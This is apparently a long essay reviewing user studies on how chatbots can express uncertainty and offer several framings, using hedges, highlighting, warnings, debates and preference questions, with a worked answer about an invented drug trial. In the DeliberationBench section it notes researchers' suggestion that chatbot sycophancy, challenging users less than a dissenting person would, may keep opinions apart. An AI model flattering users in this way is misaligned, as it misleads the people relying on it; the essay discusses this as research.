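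The AI's poor accuracy also made hedging look better than it would with a more accurate model. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If those effects held for other models, randomly placed hedges would lower people's overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, which lowered accuracy more when the AI was right, the threshold would be about 57%. Both thresholds are rough and don't account for people becoming more careful in general, but they show why hedges need to be better placed when the model is more accurate.

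*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) later tested placement directly, using a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it out. In the experiment, 210 people judged recorded moves, mostly without seeing the board. With the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones.

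The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message, and a hedge to moves they knew were wrong. People accepted fewer of the wrong moves, down to 36%, and still accepted 74% of the right ones. A real AI has no list of wrong moves to work from, so the team also tested hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, which barely predicted its errors. People deferred to these hedges without making better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues warn that hedges placed this way can do more harm than good.

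The puzzle differs from medical research in an important way, since a precise description lets people spot a wrong piece for themselves. The judgments also had no consequences for the participants. Still, the result agrees with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that readers judged answers better when the wording matched the model's confidence. (Poelitz and colleagues describe Kim and colleagues' hedges as having failed to improve accuracy, but the original figures show that the first-person ones did improve it.)

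### Marks inside an answer

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't tell readers which part is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested more precise marks in an experiment published in May 2026. They gave 192 people eight medical questions like those in the earlier study, with answers from GPT-4o-mini that were again right half the time. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and the others each saw one of these:

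- **Words (tokens).** Red shading marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **Reasoning steps (relations).** A diagram showed the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score.
- **Whole answer.** A bar showed one uncertainty score.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Own answer was right | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
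| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |

Shading the uncertain words raised people's agreement with the AI by about six points, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so accuracy did not improve. The team suggests that the shading reassured people, because readers who see only a few words in red may take the rest of the answer to be reliable.

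Shading low-probability words is a poor guide to which facts are doubtful, because a word's probability depends on style as well as fact. "Begin" may be shaded only because "start" would do equally well, while a false date would be left unshaded if the model gave it a high probability.

The diagram of reasoning steps, by contrast, reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying on the AI more often, although they did not agree with it more. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking other sources. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

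Showing one score for the AI's whole answer made people less sure of their own answers but had no clear effect on agreement, accuracy or checking.

Checking less did not measurably reduce participants' accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard that checking often failed. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half right. A warning can prompt people to check, but they also need to understand what they find.

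The experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of the display. The three displays looked different and used different estimates of uncertainty, and only the diagram set out arguments for and against the answer. The team also didn't correct the model's scores, which can be overconfident, because they wanted to test what current systems might show. Marks that tracked errors better might have improved accuracy.

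### Warnings in long answers

Readers of a long answer also have to decide what to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that highlights and ranks doubtful passages. For each passage, it explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as searching the web or asking the model to clarify. It can also flag a doubtful relation between two statements, such as dates that conflict.

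In a study published in July 2026, 18 people used both U-Lens and a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They had to prepare AI-written texts for a teammate and could check only five items in each.

| Outcome | Simple labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on items without an error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time taken | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
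| Correct judgments about checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

The difference in correct judgments was not significant, but the other three differences were. U-Lens therefore helped people spend their effort where the errors were, but it is unclear whether it helped them judge what they found. People followed the tool's main suggestion in only 43 of 90 checks, so they did not simply obey it. Several said it helped them decide what to ask or search for.

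The main danger is that readers may not check the sentences U-Lens leaves unmarked. One participant said of a possible error in such a sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Six of the 18 participants worried that following the marks broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. Eight found the explanations too long or repetitive. The study didn't measure how many errors people left in the text, so it can't show whether they missed more errors through narrower attention than they caught through better-aimed checks.

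The study also compared two kinds of warning with each other, so it doesn't show that either is better than none. The participants were 18 to 26 years old, and the texts came from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A stronger model would probably make fewer errors, but those errors might be harder for such a tool to find.

### Removing the doubtful parts

Do and Geyer asked whether a chatbot should show doubtful content at all. They had 148 employees of one company imagine they were journalists and read short biographies written by ChatGPT. Human raters had labelled each fact as true or false, and on average 43% were false. Each participant saw one of five versions, then judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could check the person's Wikipedia page.

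| Version | Example | Trust (1–5) | Judged the statement correctly | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950" | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | Same text, with the false part in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | Same text, with the true part in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False parts removed | "He studied architecture [..]" | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
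| False parts made vague | "He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s" | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

People trusted the AI significantly more when the false parts were missing or vague than in the other three versions. These readers also judged statements significantly more accurately than people who saw the false parts highlighted. Do and Geyer conclude that hiding false content produced better-calibrated trust than the ordinary answer did. Their tests don't establish this, because correct judgments did not differ significantly between the ordinary version and the two that hid false content.

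The higher trust was justified because removing the false parts left only true ones. But identifying the false parts required human labels. A chatbot that relied on its own estimates would sometimes delete true claims and keep false ones, with no mark to warn readers.

More surprisingly, people who saw the orange highlighting did no better than those who saw plain text, even though the highlighting matched the human labels exactly. Perhaps so much orange was hard to use, or people forgot what the colour meant, but the study didn't test these explanations.

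Hiding doubtful content works badly when the doubt concerns the answer itself. A user asking about the invented trial wants to know whether the drug prevents the illness, and that is the doubtful part. If a chatbot removed it, the user would learn only that researchers had run a trial. A vague replacement, such as "the drug may have some effect", would be true but nearly useless. Do and Geyer similarly recommend little or no vagueness for health decisions.

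### General warnings

Most chatbots show a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under every answer. In a study published in November 2026, Zhou, Tu and colleagues tested whether more detailed warnings work better. They randomly assigned 500 Americans to see either the usual line or a series of cards. Each card described a risk of LLMs, gave an example of a poor answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. Some people also saw cards about how LLMs work. Everyone then read five conversations about health and rated how much they trusted AI for health information.

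Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining how LLMs produce these risks had no clear further effect.

The team had also predicted that the cards would make people more confident about deciding when to use an LLM, but average confidence was 3.97 with the usual line and 3.85 with the cards, which was not a significant difference. The written comments may explain this. Many people concluded that they should be cautious and verify important information, but few wrote what they would verify or how.

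Less confidence might be an improvement for people who know least about LLMs, so it isn't obvious that the cards should have raised confidence. Among people who saw only the usual line, the least informed trusted LLMs most and were surest about when to use them. The cards brought the least-informed people's trust and confidence closer to those of better-informed people. However, participants didn't have to decide whether to rely on a particular answer, so the study can't show whether the cards would have improved those decisions.

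The cards made people less inclined to choose an LLM over a traditional search for medical questions and for advice on living with a condition. For emotional companionship, people preferred an LLM whether or not they were shown the cards.

Both groups saw some kind of warning, so the study doesn't show whether the warning "AI can make mistakes" has any effect. It does show the limit of giving the same warning with every answer, which is that users still don't know whether a particular answer about a drug contains a mistake.

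### When a chatbot hedges everything

The main objection to stating uncertainty is that readers may learn to ignore hedges if a chatbot hedges every answer. If it instead refuses to respond whenever the answer is uncertain, it withholds much useful information.

Hedging every answer doesn't help readers tell which ones are wrong. Suppose 25 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong. If it hedges all of them, a hedged answer has a 25% chance of being wrong, which is what a reader would have assumed without the hedge. If it hedges 20 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, two thirds of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with about 7% of the unhedged ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) write in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model that hedges uniformly "provides no signal".

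Current models often give wrong answers without hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge was a real but weak warning. A reader who rejected every hedged answer would have avoided about a quarter of the wrong answers and lost about a ninth of the right ones. If models hedged every answer, hedges would no longer help readers tell which answers were more likely to be wrong.

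Readers may learn to ignore frequent hedges, but this is less certain because experiments with eight questions are too short to show it. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its advice more than its stated confidence did, so users who keep seeing hedged answers turn out to be right will probably start to discount the hedges. The trivia game described earlier gives another reason to expect this, since people judged a phrase against the AI's usual way of speaking.

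Frequent hedging may also drive users away. In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges made people want to use the AI less, and one participant called its answers "very non-committal". A developer might accept losing some users if the hedges marked real doubts, but otherwise users may switch to a chatbot that sounds more certain and is no more accurate.

The second part of the objection is about refusing to answer. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25 of every 100 questions wrong and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as published methods do. To reduce its wrong answers to 5, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers, or about 39 of 75. Even with the best separation typically reported, it would have to withhold about 28% of them. This happens even though its confidence is well calibrated, because many right and wrong answers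 get similar confidence scores.

Yona and colleagues therefore propose that a model should give its answer and hedge it according to its confidence in that answer. "I'm not sure" would then mean that the model might well give a conflicting answer if asked again. This keeps the many right answers that are lost when a model refuses to answer. But hedging is limited by the same overlap in confidence between right and wrong answers, so some right answers will be hedged and some wrong ones won't. If a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, it will do so without a hedge, and the error can be corrected only by improving the model's knowledge.

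### Naming the claim and the cause

A better reply to the objection is that a hedge should apply to a particular claim and give the reason for the doubt. Here is the same sentence about the invented trial in three versions:

- **No hedge:** "The drug halves the risk of the illness."
- **General hedge:** "The drug may possibly reduce the risk of the illness, but results can vary and more research is needed."
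- **Specific hedge:** "In a one-year trial, 10 of 500 people on the drug and 20 of 500 on placebo fell ill, but with so few cases, chance could explain the difference."

The general hedge would fit almost any drug, including one that had succeeded in twenty large trials, so readers learn little about this drug from it. The specific hedge gives the counts without a "may", because the researchers did count 10 and 20 cases, and limits the doubt to whether the drug caused the difference. It also includes the reason for the doubt, from which readers can infer that a trial with more cases would help.

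Stating the cause of uncertainty matters because readers will otherwise guess it. When Kim and colleagues asked people why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of those who saw "I'm not sure" attributed it to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw "It's not clear". The second group more often thought that the question was hard or that the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information. The researchers had assigned both phrases at random, so neither group could have known the real reason.

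A chatbot can use different wording for each of the three kinds of uncertainty:

| Cause of the doubt | Wording | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks information | "I couldn't find the trial's figures on side effects, but the full report may include them." | Look up the report |
| The evidence is weak | "Only 30 people fell ill, so the trial can't settle whether the drug works." | Wait for a larger trial, or decide knowing that the drug may not work |
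| People disagree about values | "Doctors who accept these figures disagree about whether the possible benefit justifies a daily pill." | Weigh the benefit against the burden |

Models can report weaknesses in the evidence more easily than they can flag their own mistakes. A model has to detect a mistake before it can hedge it, and current confidence estimates detect mistakes only moderately well. But if a trial was small, the trial report already contains that fact, and the model only has to include it. Models often omit such details when they summarise, but developers can check a summary against its source.

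The evidence for specific hedges is promising but incomplete. The puzzle experiment supports placing hedges on the right claims, and U-Lens suggests that explaining a doubt helps people direct their checks. However, the diagram of reasoning steps also tied uncertainty to particular claims, and people checked less. The harm would depend on the cause of the doubt. Searching less would matter little if the only trial was too small, but it could do a lot of harm to a reader who needed the missing figures on side effects.

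The experiments that measured accuracy also used questions with known answers, whereas readers should remain unsure about the invented drug. Researchers could test the three sentences by asking readers the questions suggested earlier about risk and certainty, along with what they would do next. The general hedge might make readers just as unsure as the specific one, but it would leave them unable to say how many people fell ill, and they might not know whether to look for more information or wait for another trial.

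## Presenting more than one framing in an answer

An answer can state its doubts precisely and still describe the evidence in only one way. The other remedy is to give readers more than one framing, so that a single choice of wording, argument or assumption doesn't decide what they conclude. A chatbot can do this in four ways:

| Form | Example from the invented trial | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
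| The same number in two formats | "2 in 100 fell ill on the drug, so 98 in 100 stayed well" | A known result whose size readers may misjudge |
| Arguments for and against a claim | Half as many people fell ill on the drug, but only 30 fell ill in total | Weak or conflicting evidence |
| Several independently generated answers | Three replies to the same question, only two of which conclude that the drug works | A model that may lack the information |
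| Answers organised by the assumptions that separate them | One answer for people who would mind a daily pill and one for people who wouldn't | Disagreement about values or definitions |

Presenting several framings in the wrong form wastes the reader's effort. If the model knows nothing about a car, the reader can't learn its fuel economy from arguments for and against. Three separate replies about a dispute between doctors may differ without showing why.

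Giving a number in a second format adds only a few words, but it can't show that the drug might not work. It also doesn't guarantee that readers will reach a middle view, as Gaines's version of the disease problem showed. The other three forms add more to an answer and can do more harm.

### Arguments for and against a claim

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested "contrastive explanations", which put a model's case for a claim beside its case against. They gave each of 80 people 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection that people had written to be hard to verify. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, wrote the explanations using passages from Wikipedia. When it gave a single verdict, the verdict was correct for 78% of the claims.

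This table shows how often people judged the claims correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's single verdict was right.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who saw one explanation tended to follow it even when it was wrong. Showing both sides reduced this over-reliance and raised accuracy by 21 percentage points when ChatGPT was wrong. But it lowered accuracy by 14 points when ChatGPT was right, which was far more often. These figures imply that showing both sides would lower overall accuracy by about six points for a model that is right 78% of the time, and leave it unchanged for a model that is right 60% of the time.

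Each group had only 16 people, so these are rough estimates. The people who saw both sides didn't see ChatGPT's verdict, which could explain part of their loss. Si and colleagues didn't test a chatbot that presents both sides and then gives its verdict.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered difficult factual questions with a model's help, and some also saw its arguments for both possible answers. The two groups were about equally accurate, but those who saw the arguments had worse Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between confidence and the actual outcome. The arguments seemed to help only in the rare cases where the model was wrong.

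Debates look better in research on whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o argue for opposite verdicts on fact-checked claims about COVID-19. The 68 participants could question both sides over three rounds. In other sessions, they questioned a single adviser whose assigned verdict was right about half the time. People judged 70.1% of claims correctly after a debate and 60.0% after talking to one adviser. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate.

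An adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline, though. The published counts imply that people were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates held, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead people to more correct answers than the debate did. That threshold might be higher with stronger debaters, or lower if people learned to trust a reliable adviser.

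*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar benefit on less familiar subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, which covered topics such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Even so, 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Accuracy on related questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper describes as the benefit carrying over, but this increase was far from significant.

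On a routine factual question that a model nearly always gets right, a verdict with sources will probably serve readers better than arguments for and against. Those arguments are more useful when the model is unreliable or the evidence is mixed.

### Several answers to the same question

Showing users two replies to the same question would reveal some of the ordinary variation between answers described earlier.

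*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants then read one, two or three AI-written passages, each naming either the United Kingdom, which is correct, or Germany. People who saw conflicting passages thought the AI was less capable. They also scored higher on questions about the passages and the correct answer, but only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many passages were correct. In separate analyses, conflict helped people who read two passages but not those who read three.

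Agreement between the passages was very persuasive. When all the passages gave the same answer, 54 of the 57 people who had first answered differently switched to it. When three passages disagreed, 38 of the 54 people whose first answer differed from the majority answer switched to the majority answer. These 38 included 11 of the 16 people who had started with the right answer and seen a wrong majority.

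This is a serious drawback, because a model that repeats the same mistake will produce several wrong answers that agree. Of the 19 people who started with the right answer and saw only wrong passages, 18 abandoned that answer. The experiment used a single question, so these shares may not apply elsewhere. Still, a display of several answers should at least warn readers that agreement among them isn't independent confirmation.

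A contradiction within an answer can also alert readers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 Americans difficult factual questions and an AI that was right half the time. In one wrong response, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had such contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so other differences between the questions may have contributed. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also found that people relied less on inconsistent responses.

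Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also varied whether the AI gave an explanation and links to sources. This table shows how often people's own answers were right.

| What the AI gave | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, because they give readers an account of the facts that doesn't come from the model. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they didn't, although more careful people may have been more likely to click.

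Putting the evidence closer to the answer may help. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people could click to reveal two evidence passages. Adding an explanation didn't increase over-reliance in this study, and participants' comments suggest they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

### Answers organised by their assumptions

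Readers who see several conflicting answers still have to work out why the answers differ. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shows the choices behind each answer. The idea comes from multiverse analysis in statistics, in which researchers analyse the same data in many defensible ways and report how the conclusion changes.

One of their examples is the question "Should we fear death?" The user first chooses how to approach it. Someone who asks what death takes away may conclude that we should fear it because it deprives us of the life we might have had. Someone who starts from the experience of facing death may conclude that people who fear it misunderstand what gives life urgency. Each choice leads to further ones, forming a tree with answers at the ends of its branches. Users can follow a choice forward to its answers or trace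 an answer back to the choices that led to it.

Three AI agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, build the tree. One writes it, another checks it and a third repairs the parts that fail. The checker looks for six properties:

- Each reasoning step has a clear effect, so two reasonable people would reach roughly the same result from it.
- An option commits the user to nothing beyond what its wording states.
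- The options at each choice really differ.
- No option contradicts an earlier choice.
- No plausible option is missing.
- Each question follows naturally from the ones before it.

Fields differ in what counts as a clear step or a missing option, so the team adjusted the system with a philosophy professor, an AI alignment researcher and a poet. The checks then matched the expert's verdict on 91% of new test cases. On average, the trees have 60 choices and 140 answers in philosophy, and 464 choices and 632 answers in poetry.

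Fifteen students tried the system, five each from philosophy, alignment and poetry. The philosophy students wrote an essay after using ChatGPT and revised it after using the tree. The alignment students described how an AI should answer a contentious request after ranking four sample answers, then again after exploring the tree. The poetry students gathered material for a poem, first with ChatGPT and then from the tree.

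All five philosophy students changed their essays. One reversed their answer, and another added only open questions. One philosophy student kept their view that we should fear death but realised that "people are fundamentally interpreting this question differently". Two alignment students changed their ideal answer, and the other three added considerations or an offer of help. Four of the poetry students learned something about poetry from the tree, and none did from ChatGPT.

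The tree also had drawbacks. One philosophy student found it "overwhelming", and another worried about losing the original question. A poetry student felt "cluttered" by so many lines and learned nothing. Two alignment students became less confident, and one said this was because they had more clarity. Lower confidence may be an improvement if they had been too sure.

Every student used the ordinary method first, so some of the revisions may have come from having more time to think. The study also relied on the students' own accounts and didn't test whether their essays or ideas improved. The results are promising early evidence that people can use such a tree, but they can't show that the tree is better than a short answer that states its main assumptions.

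The doctors' dispute probably needs only that short answer. A chatbot can say that the doctors disagree about what counts as the illness and how much benefit justifies the pill, and explain how the answer depends on both.

### Asking the user what they mean

If a user already knows which interpretation they want, the chatbot can ask which one instead of listing them all. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after a chatbot asks. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock, with a list of firm requirements. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing each recommendation, and the other half saw it straight away. Two of every three recommendations broke one requirement.

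| Outcome | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the assistant understood their needs (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reviewing the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty response unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered the assistant's questions felt better understood, but they checked its responses less and accepted more mistakes. They were most likely to miss mistakes on topics the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of responses with such a mistake, compared with 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install a lock themselves, then recommend one that fit their preference but would arrive a week too late.

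The questions also helped, since people made fewer requests for changes based on personal preference. Zheng and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a response that fitted the person's preferences. They also compared asking questions only with not asking them, so we don't know whether a list of interpretations would have led to more careful checking.

Asking the user what they mean makes sense when the possible meanings lead to different answers and the user can easily choose between them. Someone asking about the invented drug might care about any case of the illness or only serious ones. After the user replies, the chatbot still has to state the trial's limits clearly, because the user may be less inclined to look for them.

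### Testing a model's influence on opinions

When people disagree about values, researchers need a way to judge a chatbot's influence that doesn't depend on which verdict is right. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares that influence with the effect of a deliberative poll, a process that many people would consider fair. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts with competing views. Organisers measure the participants' opinions before and afterwards.

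The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, climate policy and chatbots. They then had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed one of the poll topics, and the rest talked about travel. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations about poll topics, but not after those about travel. The six models had similar effects.

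But the chatbots did not bring people closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had shrunk by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, but it hardly changed after the chatbot conversations. The overall spread of opinions grew slightly, although not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that sycophancy might explain this, since a chatbot may challenge people less than someone who disagrees with them would.

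This is a useful test for questions without a correct answer, and a model that pushed opinions in the opposite direction from the polls would be worth investigating. But passing it doesn't show that a model's answers are balanced, because a one-sided answer could move people in the same direction as a fair discussion. A model could also fail for a good reason, such as having better information than the poll's participants. The researchers therefore advise against training models to match the polls.

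### False balance

The most serious objection to showing several framings is that it can create false balance by presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. A chatbot that gave equal space to the cases for and against human-caused climate change would mislead readers even if it quoted each side accurately. The drop from 87% to 73% in Si and colleagues' experiment shows the danger, since many people missed a right answer they would otherwise have accepted. Models can also argue well for falsehoods. When asked to support a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, ChatGPT repeated the wrong ranking as a fact from Wikipedia.

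Giving both sides equal space doesn't always mislead people, though. In Rahman and colleagues' debates about claims with known answers, both sides had the same number of turns, and accuracy still rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Participants with mainstream views about COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser.

However, the debaters could attack each other's arguments, participants could question them, and a session took about 11 minutes. Two short lists of arguments offer none of those protections. The researchers had also chosen claims that people found difficult, so participants had plenty of room to improve. On a question like whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, presenting a case against could do little except confuse people.

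An answer can avoid most of this danger by giving a conclusion and explaining how strong each side's evidence is. If a question is settled, the answer should say so plainly. If the user is likely to have seen a popular opposing argument, the answer can mention it and explain why it fails.

### Length and readers' preferences

More framings can also make an answer longer, and extra length can make readers more confident than they should be. In the Nobel experiment, two passages helped more than three, and some students found the multiverse overwhelming or cluttered. But broader answers don't have to be longer, as Leung and Urminsky showed with chatbots that had equal word limits. Most of the added length comes from whole alternative answers. A second number format or a sentence about a disputed assumption takes little space, but an answer should include one only if it could change what the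 reader believes or does.

Another worry is that readers will pick the framing they already like. Lee and colleagues found that some participants who noticed a conflict chose the passage that seemed more fluent or fitted what they already knew. But people don't always defend their starting view. In the COVID-19 debates, accuracy also rose among participants who were sceptical of mainstream views, from 62.0% to 69.0%.

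Letting readers pick a framing is a problem for some questions but not others. Someone who dislikes taking daily pills can reasonably give that burden more weight than someone who doesn't mind it. But both need the same facts, so the framings should differ only in how they weigh the 4 in 100 and the 2 in 100. If one framing calls the drug proven and another calls it useless, readers can choose a false belief that suits them.

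### Who chooses the framings

Even when an answer includes many framings, the model still selects which ones appear. Ye and colleagues' completeness check looks for missing options, but the same model writes and checks the tree, so it may miss the same option twice. One expert in each field shaped the system's standard for good reasoning, and another expert might have wanted different questions. One alignment student estimated that the tree covered about 90% of the outputs they would expect, which is encouraging, but a student may also fail to notice what is missing.

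Human processes have this problem too. Experts choose the briefing material for deliberative polls, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can choose it from a "view from nowhere".

Offering several framings therefore doesn't make a model neutral, but it does make some of the model's choices visible, so users can question them and developers can compare them with lists from several experts. Links to sources let readers look beyond the model's selection, but participants in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment clicked few links. This suggests that many readers won't look further, so the main answer has to include the most important alternatives.

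### A complete answer about the invented trial

Suppose that the invented trial is the only one, and a user asks whether the drug prevents the illness. A chatbot could answer like this:

> The drug may halve the risk of the illness, but it may also do nothing. The only trial followed 1,000 adults aged 40 to 60 for one year, half on the drug and half on a placebo. On the drug, 2 in 100 people fell ill and 98 in 100 stayed well. On placebo, 4 in 100 fell ill and 96 in 100 stayed well. Only 30 people fell ill, so the difference could be due to chance. For every 1,000 people like these, the results are consistent with anything from about 30 fewer cases with the drug to about 2 more (an approximate 95% interval). They may not apply to other ages or to longer use. I couldn't find the trial's figures on side effects, but the full report may include them. If the drug does halve the risk, about 50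 people would have to take it for a year to prevent one case. Whether that would justify a daily pill depends on how much you would mind the illness and the pill.

The conclusion comes first because the user asked a yes-or-no question and may not read further. It gives both the best estimate and the main doubt, since "it may halve the risk" alone would sound too hopeful and "we don't know" alone could sound like evidence that the drug fails. The same opening would answer "Does the drug not work?"

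"Halve" describes a relative reduction, so the answer soon gives the absolute risks too. It also gives the number of people who stayed well beside each risk, to show that most people avoided the illness either way.

The answer gives the interval as cases per 1,000 people. A statistician might prefer the risk ratio, which the chatbot could provide on request. Readers can see from the number of cases why the interval is so wide and that a larger trial could help.

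The answer separates the three kinds of uncertainty. Only the sentence about side effects uses "I", because that is the only point on which the chatbot itself lacks information. The final paragraph is about values and leaves the reader to decide whether the possible benefit would be enough.

The answer doesn't list arguments for and against separately, because the halved risk and the small number of cases already give the main argument on each side. It also doesn't ask a clarifying question, because the user's meaning is clear enough. If the user had mentioned being 75, the answer should have started by saying that the trial included nobody of that age.

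A shorter answer could leave out the figures for people who stayed well, since readers can work them out from the other figures. It should still include the interval, because nothing else in the answer shows how large the benefit might be or that the drug might cause a few extra cases.
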